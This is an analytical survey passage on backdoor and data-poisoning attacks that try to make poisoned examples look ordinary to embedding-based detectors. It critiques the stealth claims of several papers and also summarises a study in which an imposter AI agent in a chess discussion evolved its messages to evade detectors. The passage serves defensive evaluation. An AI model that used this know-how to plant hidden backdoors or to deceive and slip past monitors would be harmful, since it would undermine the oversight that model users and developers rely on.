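An attacker who knows that a defender will inspect embeddings can design poisoned examples whose embeddings look ordinary. Researchers have built several such attacks, but most target the features of the model that learned the backdoor, so their success does not show that the same examples would look ordinary in a frozen encoder's embedding space. These attacks are still useful for testing the scores, because an attack can lower one score and leave another almost unchanged.

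### Separation in the victim model is not inevitable

Qi and colleagues first confirmed that six earlier attacks left the poisoned samples in a visibly separate group in the victim model's features. They then designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that change only the training data. Both weaken the link between the trigger and the target label during training, so the model is less likely to learn a strong feature for the trigger alone.

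Each attack on CIFAR-10 used 150 poisons with the target label, or 0.3% of the training set. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last four columns show the percentage of those poisons each defence removed. All four defences look for separation in the victim's features.

| Attack | ASR | Silhouette | Spectral method | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
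| BadNets | 99.9% | 0.47 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 0.44 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| CL (clean-label) | 93.6% | 0.40 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 0.39 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 0.29 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blend | 89.0% | 0.26 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 0.11 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

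SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisons from every earlier attack, but at most 7% from the two new ones, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. In models retrained on the filtered data, the earlier attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 7.7%, compared with 69.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch.

The two new attacks altered another 150 and 300 images, which kept their correct labels and are not included in the removal rates. These extra images do not explain the difference, because SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of the poisons when Qi and colleagues increased their number to 300 in most of the earlier attacks.

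The low silhouette scores are better evidence here than they were for WaNet. The target class has about 5,000 clean images and only 150 poisons. If the score averages over all of them, as is usual, about 97% of it comes from clean images, and it mostly measures whether those images are closer to one another than to the poisons. Scattering the poisons would barely lower the score, but moving them towards the clean data would lower it more.

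However, the silhouette score poorly predicts which defence will work. ISSBA and CL have almost the same score, but the spectral method removed 64% of the poisons in one case and 94% in the other. Activation clustering removed none of the Blend or ISSBA poisons, while SPECTRE removed nearly all of them. A researcher who tested only activation clustering could have wrongly reported that both attacks were hidden.

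Several of the averages are close to one third or two thirds, which suggests that a defence found nearly all the poisons in some runs and none in others. An average removal rate of 33% can come from a defence that works completely in one run out of three. The ASR after filtering fits this explanation. For CL, activation clustering left an ASR of 62.2%, almost exactly two thirds of the original 93.6%.

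### How much separation remained

The new attacks reduced the separation without eliminating it. The spectral method removed 10–13% of their poisons and about 4.5% of the clean images, so it was still two to three times as likely to remove a poison as a clean image.

Qi and colleagues also used the true poison labels to fit a linear boundary between the poisoned and clean examples, then plotted each example's distance from it. The two groups were much closer together than under the earlier attacks, but a difference remained. Part of that difference may come from plotting the same examples used to fit the boundary. With samples of this size, that would typically give an AUROC of about 0.68 even if both groups came from the same distribution.

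How well the poisons are hidden depends on the victim network and the score as well as the attack. With VGG-16 instead of the original ResNet-20, the spectral method removed 59% of the Adap-Blend poisons and 53% of the Adap-Patch poisons, although the other three defences removed none. With MobileNet-V2, the spectral method removed about 3% of each, slightly less than the share of clean images it removed.

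A defence's failure against a new attack is evidence that the attack hides its poisons only if the defence works against ordinary attacks. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, SPECTRE removed none of the poisons from either new attack, but it also removed none from the ordinary attacks Blend, Dynamic and TaCT. The spectral method was more informative on this dataset because it removed 71% of the Blend poisons and only 43% of the Adap-Blend poisons, though it discarded about 18% of the clean images in both cases.

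### Far from clean data, or close to one another

Poisons can stand out by being far from clean data or by being too close to one another, and an attack can reduce one of these signs but leave the other. Tao, Wang and colleagues showed this for image encoders in their 2024 paper, *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. In their setting, the attacker trains the encoder and gives it to others, who build classifiers on it. The researchers measured the backdoored encoder's own embeddings of test images with the trigger.

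In BadEncoder, an earlier attack of this kind, the triggered images were far from the clean data and tightly concentrated. For one encoder, the distance between clean and triggered images was 0.107, about 14 times the 0.0075 between two random sets of clean images. Tao and colleagues' attack, DRUPE, trains the encoder to place triggered images within the clean distribution and spread them out.

For comparison, they also adapted two attacks from image classification, the WB attack and AdvEmbed. The distance in the table is a sliced Wasserstein distance divided by the spread of the clean data. The similarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of triggered images, which was about 0.3 for clean images. The detector Beatrix flags images whose features deviate from those of clean images. DECREE inspects the encoder, searching for a small patch that makes many images' embeddings alike.

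| Attack | ASR | Distance from clean data | Similarity among triggered images | Triggered images flagged by Beatrix | Clean images flagged by Beatrix | Backdoored encoders caught by DECREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.0% | 12.3 | 0.96 | 98.7% | 4.8% | 10 of 10 |
| WB attack | 95.4% | 2.2 | 0.96 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 10 of 10 |
| AdvEmbed | 94.9% | 2.7 | 0.98 | 0.0% | 5.2% | 10 of 10 |
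| DRUPE | 97.7% | 0.8 | 0.39 | 8.0% | 4.7% | 0 of 10 |

The first three columns are averages over nine pairs of datasets, except for AdvEmbed, which has one pair. The Beatrix results are for encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

The WB attack and AdvEmbed reduced the distance from clean data, which made Beatrix nearly useless. But they left the triggered images as concentrated as before, and DECREE flagged every encoder. A researcher who reported only the Beatrix results would have concluded that all three newer attacks were hidden.

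Beatrix's result on AdvEmbed is far from random, although Tao and colleagues describe Beatrix's accuracy of around 50% as close to random guessing. Beatrix flagged 52 of 1,000 clean images and none of 1,000 triggered ones. If the two groups had the same distribution, it should have flagged about 50 of each. The triggered images had unusually few outliers, as one would expect if they all sat close together in a typical region. Comparing the two flag rates reveals this pattern, which a detector that flags only large deviations misses.

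DRUPE has no equally obvious sign. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix flagged 8.0% of DRUPE's triggered images and 4.7% of clean ones, a difference of about three standard errors, but on STL-10, another image collection, it flagged 3.5% and 4.4%. The distance of 0.8 is hard to judge because the published averages don't include the distance between two clean sets. If the factor of 14 from the BadEncoder comparison carried over, two clean sets would be about 0.9 apart on this scale, and DRUPE's triggered images would be no farther from clean data than another clean set would be. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons use different versions of the distance.

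Its triggered images may also be more concentrated than their average similarity of 0.39 suggests. If they formed three equal clusters, with a similarity of 0.9 within each cluster and 0.1 between clusters, the average over all pairs would be only about 0.37, even though every image would be in a tight cluster.

DRUPE draws triggered images towards a few reference images, so Tao and colleagues tested a defender who could select images whose triggered versions would gather around the same reference image. DECREE's accuracy rose from 50% when such images made up 40% of the defender's set to 60% when they made up 60%, and 95% when they made up 80%. Tao and colleagues argue that a defender would be very unlikely to obtain such a set. But a researcher who already has the triggered images could look for local clusters by measuring each image's distance to its nearest neighbours.

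### A claim of blending in that rests on a plot

Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *DSBA* for a newer attack on encoders. The attack trains the encoder together with a generator that makes a faint trigger for each image, and is designed to match the distributions of clean and triggered embeddings. Its attack success rate averaged 96.0% over nine pairs of datasets.

The main evidence of concealment in the embedding space is a pair of PCA plots. BadEncoder's triggered images form a separate cluster in the backdoored encoder, while DSBA's triggered images mix with the clean ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that DSBA achieves "optimal stealth in the latent space", but they give no distance or overlap score for that space. Two-dimensional plots are limited evidence, and BadEncoder is an easy comparison because DRUPE had already greatly reduced the separation seen with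 BadEncoder.

They also ran Beatrix. On STL-10, its accuracy fell from 97.2% for BadEncoder to 48.5% for DSBA, which they again describe as approaching random guessing. The counts look more like the AdvEmbed result. Beatrix flagged 22 of 502 clean images but only 4 of 497 triggered ones, a difference of more than three standard errors. The triggered images apparently deviate less than clean images, so the two groups are not identically distributed. DECREE did not flag DSBA's encoders, so DSBA's triggered images are probably less concentrated than BadEncoder's.

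The only numerical comparison of distributions uses a different network, a pretrained Inception. Wang and colleagues report a Fréchet distance of 14.4 between clean and triggered images in its features, the lowest of eight attacks. The next lowest was 16.4, for an attack called IMPERATIVE, and BadEncoder's was 54.2. Inception did not learn the trigger, so this is a frozen-encoder test, and the distance mostly measures how much the trigger changes the image. Wang and colleagues give no baseline distance between two sets of clean images. If the triggered images are copies of the clean ones, a trigger of zero strength would also give a distance of zero, as it would in Eggen and colleagues' comparison.

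Removing the distribution-matching term from the training objective barely changed the attack success rate, which fell from 99.67% to 99.51%. But the test measured only attack success, accuracy and image quality, so it does not show that the term made poisoned embeddings resemble clean ones.

### Fake histories in a recommender

In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) poisoned recommendation models, which predict the next item from a user's history. Their attacker adds fake histories so that the model recommends an obscure target item to users who have just viewed a popular item, the trigger. The fake histories consist largely of sequences that the model already treats as likely. When fake histories made up 0.5% of the data, the share of histories ending in the trigger for which the target ranked in the top ten rose by 21.5 to 36.7 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

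A detector called FAP, with its threshold set to flag 1% of real users, caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones. That is no better than flagging users at random, which is good evidence that the attack evades FAP. But FAP examines which users interacted with which items, so its failure is not evidence about embeddings.

Zhang and colleagues extracted the recommender's embeddings and scored them by Mahalanobis distance. On all three datasets, the AUROC was substantially lower for AlignPoison than for Bandwagon, an attack that fills the fake histories with very popular items. This suggests that AlignPoison is harder to detect than Bandwagon with this score, but it could still be easy to detect. For example, AUROCs of 0.90 for AlignPoison and 0.99 for Bandwagon would fit the same ranking.

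Bandwagon may also be an easy baseline, because fake histories built from the same few items could closely resemble one another. Histories of randomly chosen items would be a useful second comparison, since they were the most effective alternative for the top ten in four of the six combinations of dataset and poisoning rate.

### Limits on each coordinate do not hide the whole vector

In *vertical federated learning*, several organisations hold different information about the same people. Each organisation converts its records into embeddings and sends them to one party, which makes the predictions. A malicious organisation can write a trigger into the embeddings it sends, without having to find an input that produces them.

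*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 variants of such attacks. Only two constrain the altered embeddings to make them less conspicuous. BackSplitVFL limits how much any one coordinate can change, and VILLAIN sets the size of the trigger based on the standard deviation of the embeddings.

Constraints like these can still leave poisoned data well separated from clean data. In the artificial case with 100 coordinates, the shift was nearly invisible in any one coordinate but gave an AUROC of 0.92 along the best direction. A cap on each coordinate limits the separation in that coordinate, but the separation along the best direction still grows with the number of coordinates the trigger uses.

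The party that makes the predictions can also compare the embeddings that different organisations send about the same person. If one embedding looks typical but does not fit the others, a score computed on it alone will miss the mismatch.

Zhao and colleagues question whether these attacks would work in practice. Each one assumes that the attacker knows something about the prediction task, such as which records belong to the target class, and a real participant often would not. They conclude that none of the existing attacks is feasible without that knowledge. A real attacker may therefore be unable to achieve the concealment measured in experiments that assume the attacker knows more.

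### Whether concealment costs the attacker success

A backdoor works only if the model responds to the trigger, so hiding an attack better might also weaken it. In the clearest test of this, Qi and colleagues held the number of Adap-Blend poisons at 150 and varied the number of additional triggered images with correct labels. Those images weaken the link between the trigger and the target label.

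| Triggered images with correct labels | ASR, no defence | Poisons removed by SPECTRE | ASR after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

The attacker faces a trade-off in the first half of the table. Going from 0 to 150 correctly labelled images lowered the ASR by 12.5 points without filtering, but raised it by about 60 points after filtering. Beyond 200 images, SPECTRE was already removing no poisons, so adding more only weakened the attack. The last column is noisy, since retraining changed the ASR by 4 to 8 points in the bottom three rows even though SPECTRE removed no poisons there.

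The attacker faces a similar choice over the number of poisons. With 50 poisons, Adap-Blend was well hidden but had an ASR of only 18%. With 1,000, both new attacks were much less well hidden, because a pattern that appears so often produces a strong feature despite the correctly labelled images. Zhao and colleagues expect a related problem for attacks with several target classes, since learning more triggers requires a stronger signal from each.

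An attacker who controls training gives up less attack success to make triggered images look clean. DRUPE's average ASR was only 1.4 points below BadEncoder's, and its triggered images were far closer to the clean data. The drop was larger for CLIP, where the ASR fell from 99.5% to 91.4%. An attacker with this control can adjust the encoder until it responds to the trigger and also produces ordinary embeddings, whereas someone who controls only the data has to rely on whatever features the victim's training produces.

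In other comparisons, the better-hidden attack was also more effective. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, AlignPoison raised the target's presence in the top ten by 36.7, 21.5 and 23.2 points on the three datasets. Bandwagon, which was easier to separate, raised it by 22.7, 11.5 and 8.5 points. Adap-Patch was less effective and more visible on VGG-16, where its ASR was 63.6% and the spectral method's removal rate was 53%, than on ResNet-20, where the figures were 97.5% and 10%. The trade-off between hiding and effectiveness therefore seems to apply when an attacker adjusts one attack against one victim, and it does not predict how two different attacks will compare.

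### Poisons where clean data is sparse

In general, we would expect the most influential poisons to lie in sparse regions, where they have fewer clean examples to outvote. Suppose a simple classifier gives each input the most common label among the training examples within a fixed distance. If an input has 99 clean neighbours labelled "cat", an attacker needs 100 poisons to change the result to "dog". If it has three, four poisons are enough. But a poison in a sparse region is far from clean examples, so its nearest-neighbour score should be suspicious.

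This is consistent with the low separation that Qi and colleagues achieved, because sparsity matters along the direction of the trigger. Clean data contains almost no images with the attacker's pattern, so a few poisons can determine what the model learns about it, even if the images are otherwise ordinary. The correctly labelled images in Adap-Blend make the pattern somewhat less sparse by adding competing examples, and the ASR fell as their number rose, as expected from the sparsity argument.

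Dense regions can also suit an attacker who wants to affect many ordinary inputs. If test inputs follow the same distribution as the training data, the dense region in the example receives 33 times as many of them as the sparse one but needs only 25 times as many poisons, so each poison affects slightly more inputs. AlignPoison depends on real users reaching the triggered context, so Zhang and colleagues model its expected effect as the frequency of the context multiplied by the attack's success within it. That frequency doesn't matter for an attack on one chosen input, which needs fewer poisons in the sparse region.

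A sparse region can also lie between classes rather than at the edge of the data, as with the ambiguous images that He and colleagues selected. Like the poison midway between the two groups of plane photographs, a poison there may pass a centroid score but fail a plain nearest-neighbour score. It may also pass the local outlier factor, because its neighbours are in sparse areas too.

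## Why an embedding can hide what other tests see

An attacker who makes poisoned embeddings overlap with clean ones defeats detectors that use only those embeddings. A detector that also uses the original text, the labels or the trained model may still succeed, because it has information that the embedding lacks.

### The limit on detectors that see only embeddings

Suppose a detector judges each example by its frozen embedding and nothing else. The argument has four steps.

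1. The detector flags every example whose embedding falls in some region $A$. Its recall $R$ is the share of poisons in that region, and its false-positive rate $F$ is the share of clean examples there.
2. The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned embeddings is the largest gap between those two shares for any region, so $R - F$ can't exceed it.
3. Every region of the embedding space corresponds to a set of inputs, namely those the encoder places there. That set contains the same shares of poisons and clean examples, so the inputs differ at least as much as the embeddings do.
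4. The inputs may differ more. If the encoder gives two inputs the same embedding, no region contains one without the other, but a detector that reads the inputs can tell them apart.

Write $P$ and $Q$ for the distributions of clean and poisoned inputs, and $P_E$ and $Q_E$ for those of their embeddings. Then

$$R - F \;\leq\; \text{TV}(P_E, Q_E) \;\leq\; \text{TV}(P, Q).$$

The right-hand part is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, a general result that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. High overlap in the embedding therefore limits only detectors that judge single examples by their embeddings. Comparing whole sets of embeddings can still reveal poisoning, because small differences add up across examples.

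### A trigger word with little effect on the embedding

Suppose a trigger word appears in every poisoned text and in 0.1% of clean texts, and the total variation distance between the embeddings is only 0.05. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an embedding detector can catch at most 6% of the poisons. A search for the word catches all of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 250 poisons among 100,000 texts, the difference is large:

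| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisons caught | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case for an embedding detector | 6% | 1% | 15 | 998 |
| Search for the trigger word | 100% | 0.1% | 250 | 100 |

The embedding detector would probably catch fewer than 6% of the poisons. It reaches 6% only if that share of the poisons falls in a region that holds 1% of the clean texts. If the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a total variation of 0.05 means a shift of about 0.13 standard deviations, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate is only 1.4%.

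However, the defender must first know which word to look for. They could find it by comparing word frequencies with those in trusted text. They would expect the trigger word in about 100 texts but find it in 350, far more than chance would explain. A new product name or a change of topic could produce the same increase, so the defender would still have to check a list of suspicious words.

A common trigger word is harder to find. If the word normally appears in 5% of texts, the defender would expect it in 5,000 texts and find it in about 5,238, an excess of 3.4 standard errors. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, roughly a dozen would show an excess that large by chance. An attacker can also use a sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, which leaves no single word to find.

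The data-processing inequality doesn't determine how much total variation a particular encoder loses. An encoder that gave every text the same embedding would reduce it to 0, while one that gave every text a different embedding would preserve all of it, even if the trigger word moved each embedding only slightly. In that second case, a detector could in principle recover the word, but a score based on distance to neighbours would probably miss it.

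The 6% limit is therefore hard to establish in practice, since one detector's poor result doesn't show that the total variation is small.

### Word counts against embeddings in a chess experiment

A comparison from outside data poisoning shows how much the choice of features can matter. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four AI agents discuss which chess move to play. In some games, one agent was an imposter that argued for a weak move. Separate detectors read the messages and tried to identify the imposter.

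Two kinds of detector used logistic regression, a simple classifier. One kind received embeddings from a frozen sentence encoder, and the other weighted counts of word pairs. The table gives their F1 scores for identifying imposters, first on strategies from the same pool as the training data and then on strategies that had evolved to evade earlier detectors.

| Features | Same pool of strategies | Evolved strategies |
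|---|---|---|
| Counts of word pairs | 0.993 | 0.411 |
| Embedding of the agent's recommendation | 0.814 | 0.494 |
| Embeddings of that message and the four opening analyses | 0.822 | 0.499 |

F1 depends on how common imposters are. About a quarter of the examples were imposters, so flagging every agent as an imposter would give an F1 of about 0.4. The word counts were therefore nearly perfect on the first test and close to useless on the second.

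On the first test, an F1 of 0.993 requires recall to exceed the false-positive rate by about 0.99, so the total variation between honest and imposter messages was at least that large. By the same calculation, an F1 of 0.822 means the total variation between their embeddings was at least 0.70. The true value could be much higher, because a better classifier might have separated the same embeddings more accurately. The experiment shows that the difference was easier to find in word counts than in embeddings, but not that the encoder had discarded it.

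The imposters' later strategies changed their vocabulary but also made their messages longer. In the last generation, their recommendations averaged 138 words, compared with about 110 for honest agents. A detector that used only the recommendation's length had an F1 of 0.692 on the evolved strategies, well above the detectors that used word counts or embeddings.

### Normal frequencies, abnormal combinations

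Poisoned data can also pass a test of each feature separately but fail a test of how the features combine. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) designed an attack on image generators that changes how often two features occur together while keeping the frequency of each the same.

Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the shares of the training data with neither feature, only the second, only the first, and both. The attack changes them to

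$$a + \varepsilon, \quad b - \varepsilon, \quad c - \varepsilon, \quad d + \varepsilon.$$

The share with the first feature is still $c + d$, and the share with the second is still $b + d$. In one example, the features are the labels "high cheekbones" and "male" in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. The attacker uses the largest possible $\varepsilon$, which is 0.29:

| Photographs | Before | After |
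|---|---|---|
| Neither label | 26% | 55% |
| Male only | 29% | 0% |
| High cheekbones only | 32% | 3% |
| Both labels | 13% | 42% |
| **All with high cheekbones** | **45%** | **45%** |
| **All male** | **42%** | **42%** |

The attacker replaces photographs with other real photographs, half of which have both the cheekbones and male labels and half of which have neither. This raises the correlation between the two labels from about −0.25 to about 0.94. The total variation distance from the original data is only 0.05 for the cheekbones label and 0.08 for the male label, but it is 0.61 for the two labels together.

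Even a detector given both labels could pick out few of the inserted photographs, because 39% of the original photographs also have both labels or neither. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would catch about 4% of the inserted photographs. The evidence of poisoning is in how common each combination of labels is across the whole collection.

The attack did affect the generators. Mohus and colleagues trained ten generators on clean data and ten on poisoned data for each setting. Poisoning raised the average correlation for this pair of labels in the generated images from −0.135 to 0.440 with one type of generator and from −0.063 to 0.161 with another.

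The claims about stealth are less convincing. The frequencies of the two labels in the generated images did not differ significantly between clean and poisoned models, but the test had little power. With one generator, the share of images with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51% across the 20 models. The paper also describes the Fréchet distances of clean and poisoned models as nearly identical, although its own test showed a significant difference for this pair of labels.

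The attack also needs far more poisons than a typical backdoor. The example replaces 58% of the training set, and in a test with another pair of labels, the effect was significant only when the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data. The example needs 35,085 replacement photographs with both labels, but the 40% of CelebA held out from training would contain only about 10,500. If the replacements came from there, many photographs would have to appear several times, and a search for exact copies would find them.

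With forty labels, a defender has 780 pairs to check against trusted data, which is easy. The check is much harder if the attacker chooses a feature that nobody has labelled. Mohus and colleagues consider it infeasible for a defender to check all the combinations and describe the work as exponential in the number of features, but by their own formula, the work of checking pairs grows only with the square of that number.

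Testing each embedding coordinate separately could miss this attack if it changes how the coordinates vary together. A measure that uses the whole vector, such as MMD or the Fréchet distance, could detect that change if the encoder represents both features and the defender has clean data for comparison.

### A formal guarantee of closeness

Some attacks come with a proof that their poisons stay near clean data. *SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives one for an attack on *dataset condensation*, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. The attacker, who controls the condensation, chooses a source class that a model often confuses with the target class, adds a faint trigger to source images and relabels them as the target class. The condensed data then carries the backdoor.

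The proof relies on three stated assumptions:

- The encoder is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that if no pixel changes by more than $r$, the embedding moves by at most $Lr$ for some constant $L$.
- The embeddings of each class lie on a smooth surface.
- Every source embedding is within a distance $\delta$ of the target class's surface.

The trigger changes each pixel by at most $\alpha\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ limits the generated pattern and $\alpha$ scales it. It therefore moves the embedding by at most $L\alpha\varepsilon$. The source image was already within $\delta$ of the target surface, so the poison is within $L\alpha\varepsilon + \delta$ of it. Clean target images lie on the surface, at distance 0. If poisons make up a share $\rho$ of the mixed class, the average distance to the surface satisfies

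$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance to the clean target surface}\right] \leq \rho\,(L\alpha\varepsilon + \delta).$$

This guarantee is weak because the average includes the clean images, so the average distance can be small even when every poison is an outlier. If poisons are 1% of the class and each lies 11 units from the surface, the average is 0.11.

The third assumption also doesn't limit $\delta$, which could be large if the two classes are far apart. With no trigger, the bound becomes $\rho\delta$, and any mislabelled source image satisfies it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out detection by a score that compares each image with others of the same label.

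Poisoned embeddings can also be close to the surface without overlapping much with clean ones. If every poison had the same embedding, at a single point on the surface, their average distance to the surface would be 0. But the total variation distance between poisoned and clean embeddings could be almost 1, because very few clean images would have that exact embedding.

A second theorem bounds the MMD between the clean and poisoned condensed datasets, but one step of its proof doesn't follow from the assumptions. That step treats the distance from a poison to the nearest clean point as an upper limit on the distance between the average clean embedding and the average poison embedding. Suppose the clean embeddings lie along a line, with half near −4 and half near +4, and all the poisons are near +4. Each poison is close to clean data, but the averages are about 4 apart.

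In their experiments, Yang and colleagues measure stealth mainly by how similar the triggered images look to the originals. These experiments support a claim about the images but do not test the theorem about embeddings.

### Evidence outside the frozen embedding

Other defences can use at least five kinds of evidence that a frozen embedding omits or obscures.

| Evidence | What a defender can check |
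|---|---|
| Raw input | Repeated words, exact copies or unusual pixels that have little effect on the embedding |
| Input and label together | Whether the label fits the content |
| Training dynamics | Whether the model learns some examples unusually fast |
| Trained weights | Whether a few channels have an unusually large effect on one output |
| Behaviour under a trigger | Whether adding the same pattern to many inputs makes the model give them all one label |

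The clearest case is the FLIP attack, which changes only labels and so leaves every frozen embedding as it was.

The data-processing inequality also applies to training. A model's weights are computed from the training set and some randomness, so they can't contain more evidence of poisoning than the full training set. But training can make that evidence much easier to find, which is why the victim model's features can separate poisons from clean data even when the two overlap in a frozen encoder's embedding space.

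These other kinds of evidence can also fail. Mohus and colleagues expect associative poisoning to escape most defences that look for unusual examples or neurons, because the attack spreads its effect over many ordinary photographs. They infer this from how the defences work and did not test it.

### Honest data that looks anomalous

Rare but honest data, like a poison, can get a high anomaly score because few reference examples resemble it. Suppose a collection of 100,000 posts contains 250 poisons in ordinary English and 1,000 honest posts in Welsh. A filter that removes the 1% of posts farthest from the average could delete every Welsh post and no poisons.

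The filter's overall false-positive rate would be about 1%, but its rate for Welsh posts would be 100%. A defender who reports only the overall rate would miss that the model had lost all its Welsh training data. Measuring the rate separately for each language would reveal the problem, if the defender knew which groups to check.

Tests of feature combinations have the same weakness. Mohus and colleagues propose flagging pairs of features with extreme associations, then altering the data to make the features independent. But the average amounts of red, green and blue in CelebA photographs are strongly correlated even without an attack. The test could flag these pairs, and removing the correlation would distort clean data. Mohus and colleagues acknowledge that some harmless associations may be stronger than the ones an attacker creates.

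Adding verified Welsh posts to the reference set would give honest Welsh posts more ordinary nearest-neighbour scores, but it would do the same for poisons written in Welsh.

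## How poisons that look clean fare against other defences

Several teams have tested whether attacks that leave little trace in one place leave more elsewhere. Most do, and another defence usually stops them. The exceptions are a few attacks that withstand many kinds of defence, and others that leave little trace only because they failed.

### Ten attacks measured in three spaces

The broadest comparison is by Tajalli and colleagues, who ran ten attacks on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. They ran nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates on each dataset, usually 5% and 0.3%. The tenth, DFBA, edits a trained model's weights without poisoning any data, so they ran it once per dataset. This produced 76 backdoored models, all ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. The researchers repeated part of the work with VGG16, another convolutional network,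 and ViT-Small, a transformer.

Their feature measures use the victim model's penultimate layer, so the results do not show whether the poisons would have looked ordinary in a frozen encoder's embedding space.

Ten measures compare images before and after the attacker adds the trigger. The three feature measures are the silhouette score, CDBI and the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance. Three more examine the network's channels, the individual feature detectors in its convolutional layers:

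- UCLC is an upper bound on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input. It needs only the weights.
- TAC is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger appears in a clean image.
- TUP combines the two. For channel $j$,

$$\text{TUP}_j = \frac{\text{TAC}_j \text{ in the backdoored model}}{\text{TAC}_j \text{ in a clean model}} \times \text{UCLC}_j.$$

A channel has a high TUP if it responds much more to the trigger than it would in a clean model and can also strongly affect later layers.

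The next table gives each attack's average percentile in each space, where 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 is the largest. BppAttack reduces the number of colours in an image, and DFST applies a style filter. Xu and colleagues designed Grond.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
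| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | **0.23** | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| WaNet | Data and training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Data and training | **0.15** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grond | Data and training | 0.42 | 0.33 | **0.19** |
| DFST | Data and training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | The trained model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

A different attack has the smallest footprint in each of the input, feature and parameter spaces. Grond is the most balanced, but it is still at the 42nd percentile in input space. Among the five attacks that need only poisoned data, BadNets has the smallest input footprint, Adap-Patch the smallest feature footprint and Narcissus the smallest parameter footprint.

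BadNets does well in input space even though its patch is visible. The patch changes only a few pixels, so it scores low on measures that add up the change over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, its total change is 13.2, compared with 46.5 for WaNet, but its largest change to any one pixel is nearly five times WaNet's.

### How far the measures agree

Tajalli and colleagues then asked whether the measures rank the 76 models in the same order. They used rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives the average correlation over pairs of measures, both for each dataset separately and for all the models together. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole attacks, because models with the same attack are not independent.

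| Spaces compared | Within datasets | All models together (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Input and input | +0.69 | +0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Feature and feature | +0.61 | +0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Parameter and parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Input and feature | −0.09 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Input and parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Feature and parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

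How much a trigger changes an image is therefore a poor predictor of how far the victim model separates the poisons. Feature and parameter footprints are more closely correlated, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

The study's title, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, suggests a stronger claim, that fainter triggers leave larger traces inside the model. The evidence for this is weaker, since the interval for the correlation between input and parameter measures includes zero. One pair of measures, total pixel change and TUP, is clearly negatively correlated (interval −0.80 to −0.47). But some of that correlation may come from TUP's formula, which divides by a clean model's response to the trigger, and that response is likely to be greater for larger triggers.

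Measures within a space also agree partly because some are calculated from others. Removing three of these derived measures reduces the gap between the average correlation within spaces and the average across spaces from 0.50 to 0.35, though the gap's interval still excludes zero. The correlation between UCLC and TAC is only 0.05.

Two of the input measures use frozen networks. One of them, LPIPS, compares an image with its triggered copy using the features of a pretrained AlexNet, and it often agrees closely with a measure of visible structure. This is some reason to doubt that a frozen network's response to a trigger predicts the victim model's response, but the evidence is indirect because LPIPS compares pairs of images rather than whole sets of embeddings.

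The rankings also depend on the victim's architecture. For the eight attacks trained on all three networks, the feature rankings had a Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.73 between ResNet18 and VGG16, but only 0.35 between ResNet18 and ViT-Small.

### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

Individual results show how the measures come apart. These are for CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the data poisoned, or 150 images.

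| Attack | ASR | Silhouette | Sliced Wasserstein | UCLC | TAC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.355 | 2.54 | 7.99 | 8.03 | 23.1 |
| DFST | 100% | 0.339 | 2.63 | 6.37 | 11.8 | 4.47 |
| Blend | 94.8% | 0.276 | 2.08 | 5.76 | 4.30 | 3.94 |
| Adap-Blend | 87.9% | 0.149 | 2.10 | 7.70 | 4.58 | 3.63 |
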